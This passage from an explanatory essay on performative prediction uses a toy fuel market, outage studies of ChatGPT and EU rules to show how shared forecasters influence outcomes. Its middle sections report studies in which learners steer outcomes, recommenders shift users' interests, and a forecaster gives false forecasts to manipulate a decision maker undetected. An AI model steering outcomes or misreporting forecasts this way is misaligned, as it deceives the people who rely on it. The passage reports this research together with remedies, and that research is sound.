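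In the shortage example, L is 1. Starting from a forecast of 0.25, a change in one household's forecast can move the probability of a shortage by at most 0.00006 × 0.75 = 0.000045, so steering through that household gains at most 0.00018. The actual gain is less than a billionth. For the shared forecast, P is 0.45 and the bound is 1.8, which is uninformative because a Brier loss can't exceed 1. The theorem can rule out worthwhile steering, but a large bound is not evidence that steering is worthwhile.

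A different bound limits how dishonest the best report can be. If we set the derivative with the total constant c to zero, we get

|p − q| = c |p − ½|,

so the report misses the true probability by c times its own distance from one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a best report under the Brier score never misses by more than this, even if the response isn't a straight line. Since p is at most one half away from ½, the error can't exceed c/2. That is 0.00003 for one household and 0.3 for all of them. The actual error of the shared forecast is 0.1, because the report can't go below zero.

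They also tested 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, far below the bound in most cases. The strength of the influence was a poor predictor of the error, with a correlation of 0.31. The position of the self-consistent forecast mattered more, as in the shortage example, where a forecast near one half leaves little reason to move the report in either direction.

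### Many small firms and one large one

Hardt and colleagues consider a market in which several firms each serve an equal share of the households. Each firm counts its own influence but takes the other firms' forecasts as given. They show that as the number of firms grows, an equilibrium in which all firms deploy the same model approaches a performatively stable point of the single-firm market. If the firms colluded, they would have a monopoly's power and would choose the single-firm market's performatively optimal point instead.

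With C firms and a total influence of 0.6, each firm takes into account only its own share, 0.6/C. The equilibrium forecast p solves 2(p − q) + (0.6/C)(1 − 2p) = 0, where q = 0.1 + 0.6p. If the solution is below zero, every firm reports 0.

| Firms | Influence each firm counts | Forecast | Probability of a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.143 | 0.186 |
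| 10 | 0.06 | 0.206 | 0.224 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.246 | 0.248 |
| 10,000 | 0.00006 | 0.24996 | 0.24998 |

Households react equally strongly in every row, but the rows differ in how much of that reaction each firm takes into account. Convergence isn't especially fast, since three firms still report zero and ten still report a forecast about four percentage points below the self-consistent one.

One shared model has the same power as the colluding firms, but it makes the same forecast only if its training accounts for that power. If training treats outcomes as fixed data, the shared model settles at 0.25, almost exactly where ten thousand tiny firms would end up. A monopoly trained in this way forecasts more honestly than five firms that each optimise on the outcomes they produce. To tell whether a forecaster has an incentive to steer outcomes, we therefore need to know both its market share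 and whether its training treats outcomes as fixed or as affected by its forecasts.

When firms differ in influence, almost all of them can forecast correctly while their weighted average is wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a simplified prediction market in which the outcome responds to the weighted average of all traders' forecasts, and show that the bound on each trader's error is proportional to that trader's own weight. Suppose one trader has half the weight in the shortage market, and thousands of small traders share the other half. The large trader reports 0 and the small ones report 0.143, so the market's forecast is 0.071. The probability of a shortage is 0.143, so the small traders are right, but the market's forecast is half the true probability. Anyone who noticed this could use the small traders' forecasts instead, but if everybody did so, the outcome would no longer respond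 to the market average.

### How the whole influence can enter anyway

Gradient descent on observed outcomes does not account for the forecast's influence on them. Farina and Perdomo's theorem on no-regret learners also applies to it if the loss is convex with bounded gradients and the steps shrink suitably. Its average regret over T rounds then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. Regret in that theorem compares the losses of different models on the same data. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if we instead score each alternative forecast on the outcomes it would have produced, low regret leads to performatively optimal forecasts.

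But gradient descent is rarely the only thing that shapes a model. Developers also choose between versions, and that choice can reward steering even if no gradient does. Suppose version A forecasts 0.25 and version B forecasts 0.15, and a developer tries them in two separate towns, each with a total influence of 0.6. Version A's forecast leads to a shortage probability of 0.25 and an expected loss of 0.1875, while version B's leads to a probability of 0.19 and a loss of 0.1555. A developer who selects for low loss would choose B, although A's forecast matches the resulting probability and B's is 0.04 too low.

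If the developer instead splits the households of one town between the versions, both face the same shortage probability, 0.22. A's loss is now 0.1725 and B's is 0.1765, so A wins. B still lowers the uncertainty, but A benefits equally. Comparing versions in successive months is like comparing them in separate towns, since each version then serves the whole market and is scored on the outcome it produced.

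*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this kind of selection in experiments. In the simplest test, a learner predicts two random quantities that average zero, so the right prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable in the next round. Learners trained with plain gradient descent almost never learned to do this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned the wrong prediction because it reduced later errors, although each learner's own gradient still did not include that effect.

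A second test showed that selection isn't necessary. An agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so cooperating lowered its immediate reward but raised its reward one round later. The researchers used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs the agent mostly cooperated anyway. Because it usually repeated its last move, it tended to be cooperating when it received the reward for having cooperated before, and its estimates attributed that reward to the current move. A forecaster that learns the average score of each possible forecast from its own records could make the same mistake. Oesterheld and colleagues note that if such a learner tries forecasts at random, its estimates converge to the scores that include the influence, and the forecast with the best estimate is performatively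 optimal.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users change in response to what they read. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate, so weak models might pass a test that stronger ones would fail. The simulation was built so that recommendations change people, so it shows only that selection can amplify such changes, not how common they are.

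To reduce steering, the researchers rotated the learners through several copies of the environment, so that a different learner would benefit from any steering. This works for the same reason as splitting one town between two versions. In the simple tests it cut steering to nearly the level of plain gradient descent, but it did not work well in the recommender simulation.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds further routes. A model may have learned to search for the forecast with the best expected score, or a model trained only on historical data may behave differently once it can tell that its forecasts have effects. For a model that searches, the size of the incentive depends on its reasoning, even when the scoring rule and the market are the same. If it answers one household and takes the other answers as given, it counts an influence of 0.00006. If it takes into account that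 the same search gives every household the same answer, it counts 0.6.

### Can a better score remove the incentive?

For yes-or-no events, a different scoring rule can make the best report almost honest. Any smooth proper scoring rule comes from a convex function G, and for an influence of c the best report, if it isn't 0 or 1, misses the true probability by

c × G′(p)/G″(p).

The Brier score has G′ = 2p − 1 and G″ = 2, which gives the earlier error of c(p − ½). Oesterheld and colleagues instead use an exponential rule with G′ = e^(Kp) and G″ = Ke^(Kp), so the error is c/K at every p. A large enough K makes this error as small as we like.

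The right K depends on whether training responds to one household's influence or to the combined influence of all households. To keep the error to one percentage point, K must be 60 if the influence is 0.6, but only 0.006 if it is 0.00006. Someone who measured only one household's influence would conclude that the ordinary Brier score was already more than good enough.

A K of 60 is also impractical. The penalty for a small error is proportional to G″, so an error near a probability of 0.75 is penalized e³⁰ (about ten trillion) times as much as the same error near 0.25. A model trained on this score would learn almost nothing about events with low probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a tight guarantee has penalties that vary exponentially in this way. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response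 of a given strength.

One alternative is to forecast what will happen under each possible reaction, for example if households buy early and if they don't. If a forecast affects the outcome only through people's reaction, it can't change the answer to either question, but it can still affect which reaction occurs. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adapts an example in which one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and a decision maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead to the first action and a Brier loss of 0.25. If the forecaster gives the first action only a 0.2 chance of success, the decision maker picks the second, and the loss falls to about 0.19. Nobody discovers that the forecast was false, because the first action is never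 tried. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general.

They propose scoring only the error, (p − q)², and leaving out the uncertainty. The true q is unknown, but we can estimate the error if the same forecast produces several independent outcomes. If the event occurs in a fraction f of m cases, then

(f − p)² − f(1 − f)/(m − 1)

equals (p − q)² on average. Suppose 50 separate towns all see a forecast of zero and five of them have shortages. The estimate is 0.01 − 0.09/49, or about 0.008. An honest forecast of 0.25 would score zero on average, so the false forecast no longer pays. Two cases are enough for the formula to be right on average, though the estimate will be noisy.

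The fuel market has only one outcome each month, so this method would need many months with the same forecast and similar conditions. The outcomes also have to be independent. If a cold front always causes shortages in all 50 towns or in none, f is always 0 or 1, so the correction is zero and the score is just the ordinary Brier score, which rewards steering.

Hudson instead scores each forecaster by its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals, so making the outcome easier to predict helps the rivals just as much. Hudson proves that with conditional forecasts and a suitable decision rule, every equilibrium leads to the decision maker's preferred action, and the forecasts about that action are honest. In a toy experiment, training on this competitive score prevented models from learning to manipulate the decision. It also removed manipulation they had already learned, faster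 and more completely than taking away the reward for manipulation did.

Competition can also help in the shortage market, where the forecasts aren't conditional. Suppose two forecasters both report 0.25, and one of them moves its report by d. Its loss minus its rival's is then

d²(1 − 2c₁),

where c₁ is that forecaster's own influence. If the two share a total of 0.6 equally, c₁ is 0.3, and moving away from the honest forecast only makes things worse for the one that moves. Above one half, moving would pay again. The forecasters must also be able to change separately. Two copies of one model that always give the same forecast have a difference of zero whatever they report, so scoring them against each other gives neither of them a reason to be honest.

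## Why does a test on one query or one user understate the influence?

A test that changes one household's forecast misses nearly all of a shared model's influence, because one household's effect on the price is too small to detect. Even if we measure that effect exactly, multiplying it by the number of households can give the wrong total. To measure the total, we have to change or remove the forecast for everybody.

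### How long would the test take?

Suppose the fuel market has a total constant of 0.8, and other factors make the price vary with a standard deviation of 1 cent a month. Raising one household's forecast by 10 cents raises the price by 10 × 0.00008 = 0.0008 cents.

We can repeat this for n months and average the results, which leaves a standard error of 1/√n cents. Researchers usually want an effect to be at least twice its standard error, so we need 0.0008 to be at least 2/√n, or

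n ≥ (2/0.0008)² = 6,250,000 months.

That is more than half a million years, even if we already know what the price would have been without the change. If we have to estimate that price from an equal number of ordinary months, the test takes 25 million months in total.

Changing everybody's forecast by 10 cents moves the price by 8 cents. This is eight times the monthly noise, so one month is enough to detect the effect. If we change the forecasts of m households together, we need (2,500/m)² months, rounded up.

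| Households changed together | Effect on the price (cents) | Months needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 6,250,000 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 625 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 1 |

The forecasts have to move in the same direction for their effects to add up. If we toss a coin for each of the 10,000 households every month to decide whether to raise or lower its forecast by 10 cents, the changes mostly cancel. The price typically moves by only 0.08 cents, so we again need 625 months.

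The influence is even harder to detect by testing a single query. If a household asks the model five times a month and gives each answer equal weight, changing one answer has a fifth of the effect of changing all five, so it takes 25 times as long to detect.

We can learn almost nothing about the total from a result of "no significant effect" in such a test. After ten years of changing one household's forecast by 10 cents, two standard errors are still 0.18 cents. Dividing by the 10-cent change and multiplying by 10,000 households gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 183 in the total constant, which is far too large to determine whether the constant is above or below 1.

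### Reactions that the test leaves out

A household's extra orders are far easier to detect than its effect on the price. But a total calculated from those orders leaves out the social multiplier, which can raise the total from 0.8 to 1.07. A forecaster who relied on the individual measurements would then expect retraining to converge when it actually diverges.

Dealers may also react differently to one extra order than to thousands. A dealer fills one extra order from stock, but if every customer orders early, the dealer may ration deliveries or send for another tanker. A test on one household can't show which of these the dealer would do.

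A test on one household also leaves out the effect of retraining, because a rise of 0.0008 cents is too small to affect next month's forecasts. A constant one-cent bias raises the price by 0.8 cents in the first month and eventually by four cents, so a one-month test shows only a fifth of the lasting effect, even if it covers the whole market.

The missing reactions can also make the total smaller, for example when households order less because they see others ordering. Trials that randomise households within one market have a related problem, called interference bias.

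### When the outcome depends on a threshold

Suppose 10,001 people vote yes or no, each independently with the same probability of voting yes, and a model's advice changes that probability. At 50 per cent, yes has an even chance of winning. If the advice raises each person's probability to 51 per cent, the expected yes vote rises by 100. The standard deviation of the yes vote is 50, so the chance of yes winning rises to about 98 per cent.

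One voter changes the result only if the other 10,000 split exactly evenly, which happens in about one in 125 elections. Raising one voter's probability by one percentage point therefore raises the chance of winning by 0.01/125, or 0.00008. Adding this up over all voters gives a rise of 80 percentage points, which would put the chance of winning at 130 per cent. The real rise is 48 points.

Adding the influences works well at 50 per cent if the change is small enough. It fails for a change of a full point because each voter matters less once yes is ahead.

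When yes starts far behind, the single-voter effects instead add up to far less than the effect of advising everyone. At 40 per cent support, the probability that the other voters split evenly is about 2 × 10⁻⁹¹, so each single-voter effect is practically zero, and so is their sum. But if the advice raises every voter's probability of voting yes by 12 points, yes almost certainly wins.

| Support before | Rise for everybody | Real change in the chance of winning | Sum of single-voter effects |
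|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 points | 7.9 points | 8.0 points |
| 50% | 1 point | 48 points | 80 points |
| 40% | 12 points | almost 100 points | almost 0 |

In the last case, a test that gave the advice to half of the voters would also find no change in the result. Average support would rise to 46 per cent, still eight standard deviations short of a majority. The result becomes uncertain only when about five in six voters get the advice.

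The addition rule still holds, but each voter's constant is 1 because the others might split evenly. The constants then add up to an upper limit of 10,001, which is too high to be useful. A fuel depot that runs out once half of the households order has the same kind of threshold.

### Performative power

Performative power, which limits the gains from steering, is the largest average change in people's data that a firm can cause by changing its whole system. To use it, a researcher chooses a population of N people, the changes that a firm could make, and the data to record about each person. Let z(u) be person u's data under the present system, and z_f(u) the same person's data if the firm made change f for everybody. In symbols, Hardt and colleagues define performative power as

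P = max over f of (1/N) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where dist measures how much the data differ and E averages over chance.

Suppose the data in the fuel market is the price each household pays, and the forecaster can move the shared forecast by up to 10 cents. Every household's price can then rise or fall by up to 8 cents, so P is 8. If the forecaster can change only one household's forecast, P is 0.0008.

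P is the largest possible effect, so the measured effect of any one permitted change is a lower bound on P. The researcher doesn't need to know the firm's aims, how many competitors it has or where its market ends.

The result depends on which changes we permit. In the market with 4,000 stove owners, moving one shared forecast by 10 cents changes the price by 1.6 cents, but moving each owner's personal forecast by 10 cents can change it by 8 cents. Hardt and colleagues prove a similar result for a model in which people change their own features to get a favourable decision from a firm's classifier. They show that the firm has the most power when it can set a separate rule for each person.

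In the same model, the effort people make to satisfy a firm is at most the extra value they get from its service over their next best option. Good alternatives therefore reduce a firm's power, and under some further assumptions, competition between two firms reduces it to zero. But testing firms one at a time can also miss most of the influence. If ten forecasters each served a tenth of the fuel market, each would have a P of 0.8 cents, but a change they all made together would move the price by 8 cents.

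### Swapping places on a page

Few researchers can change a company's system for all its users. Hardt and colleagues propose a way to calculate a population-wide effect from individual ones. Their method, discrete display design, applies to pages with several display positions, some of which people notice more than others.

On a page with two positions, researchers first measure how many clicks the top item loses when it swaps places with the one below. They then consider an update that makes this swap for every viewer at once. The firm can make this update because no score in its ranking system has to change by more than the largest gap between any viewer's top two items. If each viewer's clicks depend only on what that viewer sees, the update reduces clicks on the original top items by the average effect of the individual swaps, so performative power is at least that large.

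Hardt and colleagues applied this to search advertising, using measurements by Narayanan and Kalyanam. Showing an advertisement in the first position instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per impression, a 21 per cent increase over the second position's rate of about 0.023.

One person's clicks on an advertisement plausibly don't depend on what other people see. That assumption fails for the fuel price, because each household's price depends on the forecasts that all the others saw. It also fails for fuel orders if households copy or avoid one another. The calculated figure is still a lower bound on the real total if they copy one another, but it can be higher than the real total if they avoid one another.

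Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the effect of position in Google and Bing search results without the companies' help. They recruited 85 people, who installed a browser extension that could rearrange the results before they appeared. For each search on Google, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page alone or make one of six changes, such as swapping the first two results or hiding advertisements. The extension added a delay of about 40 milliseconds, too short to notice. If someone repeated a search, the extension kept the same arrangement.

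Over five months, the researchers recorded 56,971 clicks, almost all on Google. The top Google result got 43 per cent of clicks in its usual place and 24 per cent one place lower. Two places lower, it lost more than half its clicks. The biggest loss, 66 per cent, came from moving the result down one place and also showing advertisements and shopping boxes. That figure comes from the 3 per cent of cases in which Google would normally show a shopping box.

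The researchers multiply this loss on one page by the share of visitors it affects to calculate power over a business. Suppose a price-comparison site gets 80 per cent of its visitors from Google, 70 per cent of those come when the site is in one of the top two places, and the average loss in those places is 53 per cent. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 per cent, of the site's visitors. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that a firm needs both a strong effect on each page and a large share of the traffic to have much power.

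The researchers recruited participants personally or by email, so the sample was not random. The method also assumes that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect how people behave in the next. A permanent change might have a different effect, because users who kept finding poor results at the top might start looking further down. An experiment on Bing during the European Commission's investigation of Google had to stop after a week because users reacted to the poorer results.

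### When a model goes offline

An outage removes a model for all its users at once, which researchers could hardly arrange themselves. Suppose the shared fuel forecast would have been 110 cents, leading to a price of 108. The service fails before anybody sees the forecast, so the households rely on last month's price of 100 instead, and the new price is 100. A 10-cent difference in expectations changed the price by 8 cents, so the total constant is 0.8.

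If half of the households switch to another app that also forecasts 110, the price falls only to 104, and someone who didn't know about the switch would estimate a constant of 0.4. Studies of real outages are also limited because nobody knows what the model would have forecast. Researchers can measure what changes when the model disappears, but not how much the outcome moves per unit of forecast.

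*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading in American shares fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. Eight major outages occurred during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. Two articles from the researchers' university give different figures for the fall. *Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong) puts it at about 10 per cent of average trading volume, and *Accounting for AI in the stock market* (Lee) at about 6 per cent.

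Trading did not drop until about half an hour into a ChatGPT outage, which suggests that investors used it to analyse information rather than to place orders. Trading fell more for companies that had just published news. Prices also varied less during outages, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a sign that fewer people were trading on information.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) examines small investors' trading during 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. For each of 2,340 shares, it compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 per cent and their number of trades by 6.3 per cent.

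Share prices also moved together less during outages. The strongest common pattern in price movements across the market explained 11 per cent of the variation, compared with 17 per cent at other times. Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5 per cent, and volatility specific to individual companies fell by 12.1 per cent. We would expect this if ChatGPT gives many investors similar advice, because the common part of their errors doesn't cancel. A test on one investor could not have shown this, because it would not measure whether other people were making the same trades.

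The two studies disagree about whether this influence is good for markets. Cheng and colleagues find that ChatGPT makes share prices reflect companies' prospects better in the long run. Xiaoxue He argues that it makes small investors overreact together, citing evidence that their selling pushes prices down when ChatGPT is available and that prices later recover. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on volatility, since most of the key estimates are significant only at the 10 per cent level. Xiaoxue He also had no data on what investors asked or which of them used ChatGPT, and some may have switched to other AI models during outages.

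Both studies cover a period when many investors did not use AI. In Lee's article, Cheng says that the gain in market efficiency came from relatively few people trading with ChatGPT's help, and that the gain might not continue if everybody did.

Gains to individual users are also a poor guide to the total. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025), which also uses ChatGPT outages, reports that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 3 to 5 per cent a year higher than other hedge funds did. We can't multiply this gain by the number of investors, because abnormal returns measure performance relative to the market, and investors as a whole can't beat the market.

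### Influence that outlasts the outage

An outage shows only the influence that ends when the model goes offline. If the fuel forecast disappears in November, the tanks that households filled early in October stay full.

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, found a clear case of this among automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain. These traders run bots that look for price differences between exchanges or exploit other people's pending orders. The blockchain records when somebody releases a new bot and what the bot does. Wu compared this activity with records of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers from 2025 and 2026.

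When OpenAI or Anthropic had an eight-hour disruption, the number of operators releasing new trading code fell to 0.67 of its normal level that day, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.92. Two days later it was 0.66, probably because the outage had interrupted work that would have been ready by then. The same operators' contracts for other purposes showed no clear fall, so a general slowdown is unlikely to explain the result.

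During outages, bots that were already running kept trading at about their usual rate. For trades that exploit price differences, the main comparison rules out a fall of more than about a tenth. Anyone who looked only at outages would conclude that AI had no influence on trading, even though AI seems to have helped people write the bots.

The one exception was that bots repaid far fewer risky loans than normal in exchange for borrowers' collateral during outages. But the drop didn't clearly begin and end with the outages, and these repayments also depend on price falls that put loans at risk. Wu's evidence that traders use AI is also indirect, since the blockchain doesn't show which tools they use.

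### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A longer interruption gives people more time to use up old advice, but also to find alternatives. On 31 March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority objected to how ChatGPT handled personal data. The service returned on 28 April.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examined how the ban affected Italian companies. It measured each company's exposure by how many of its tasks ChatGPT could do or help with, and matched Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. The more exposed Italian companies lost about 9 per cent of their value relative to the others during the ban. Financial analysts in Italy also published fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

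Yet the overall value of the Italian stock market didn't change significantly. Comparing companies shows that the ban hurt some more than others, but it misses any effect that was the same for all of them. The change in the whole market would include that effect, but there was only one ban, and nobody knows how the market would have moved without it. Bertomeu and colleagues also suggest that large listed companies may have gained because the ban held back smaller, unlisted rivals.

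The 9 per cent reflects more than the value of one month with ChatGPT. Exposed companies didn't recover in the two months after the service returned, perhaps because investors expected more regulation. People could also get round the ban. Bertomeu and colleagues cite a study of programmers whose output fell at first but recovered within days, while searches for tools to bypass the block increased.

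### Rules that count users

Some European rules apply to a service because of how many people use it, regardless of the effect of any single answer. The Digital Services Act imposes its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union, about a tenth of the population.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission applied this tier to an AI chatbot for the first time when it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. OpenAI must submit to independent audits and assess systemic risks every year, including risks to elections, public security and users' mental wellbeing. A breach can cost it up to 6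 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the duties apply from January 2027. They point out that the 159 million includes only people who use ChatGPT to search the web. Many conversations don't involve a search, and it isn't settled how far the duties cover them. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to include the chat function in its risk assessment as a related system.

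The EU's AI Act applies to models rather than services. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, regardless of how many people use it. The European Commission can also designate models below that level if their capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria for this decision, set out in Annex XIII, include the number of business and end users (*Recital 111*).

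Counting a model's users gives a better estimate of how many people a shared error can reach than counting the users of one service. If ten services each have 30 million users and run on the same model, none meets the threshold of 45 million users, but an error in the model can reach the users of all ten.

However, the total influence depends on more than the number of users. The fuel market has 10,000 households, far too few for either rule to apply, but its total constant is 0.8. A service with 159 million users may have little influence on any particular price or vote if those users ask about unrelated things or ignore the answers.

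The Digital Services Act could help researchers measure the rest. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers can request data from designated services to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Similar data from ChatGPT could show what people asked and what answers they received before an outage or a model update, which researchers could not observe in the studies of share trading.
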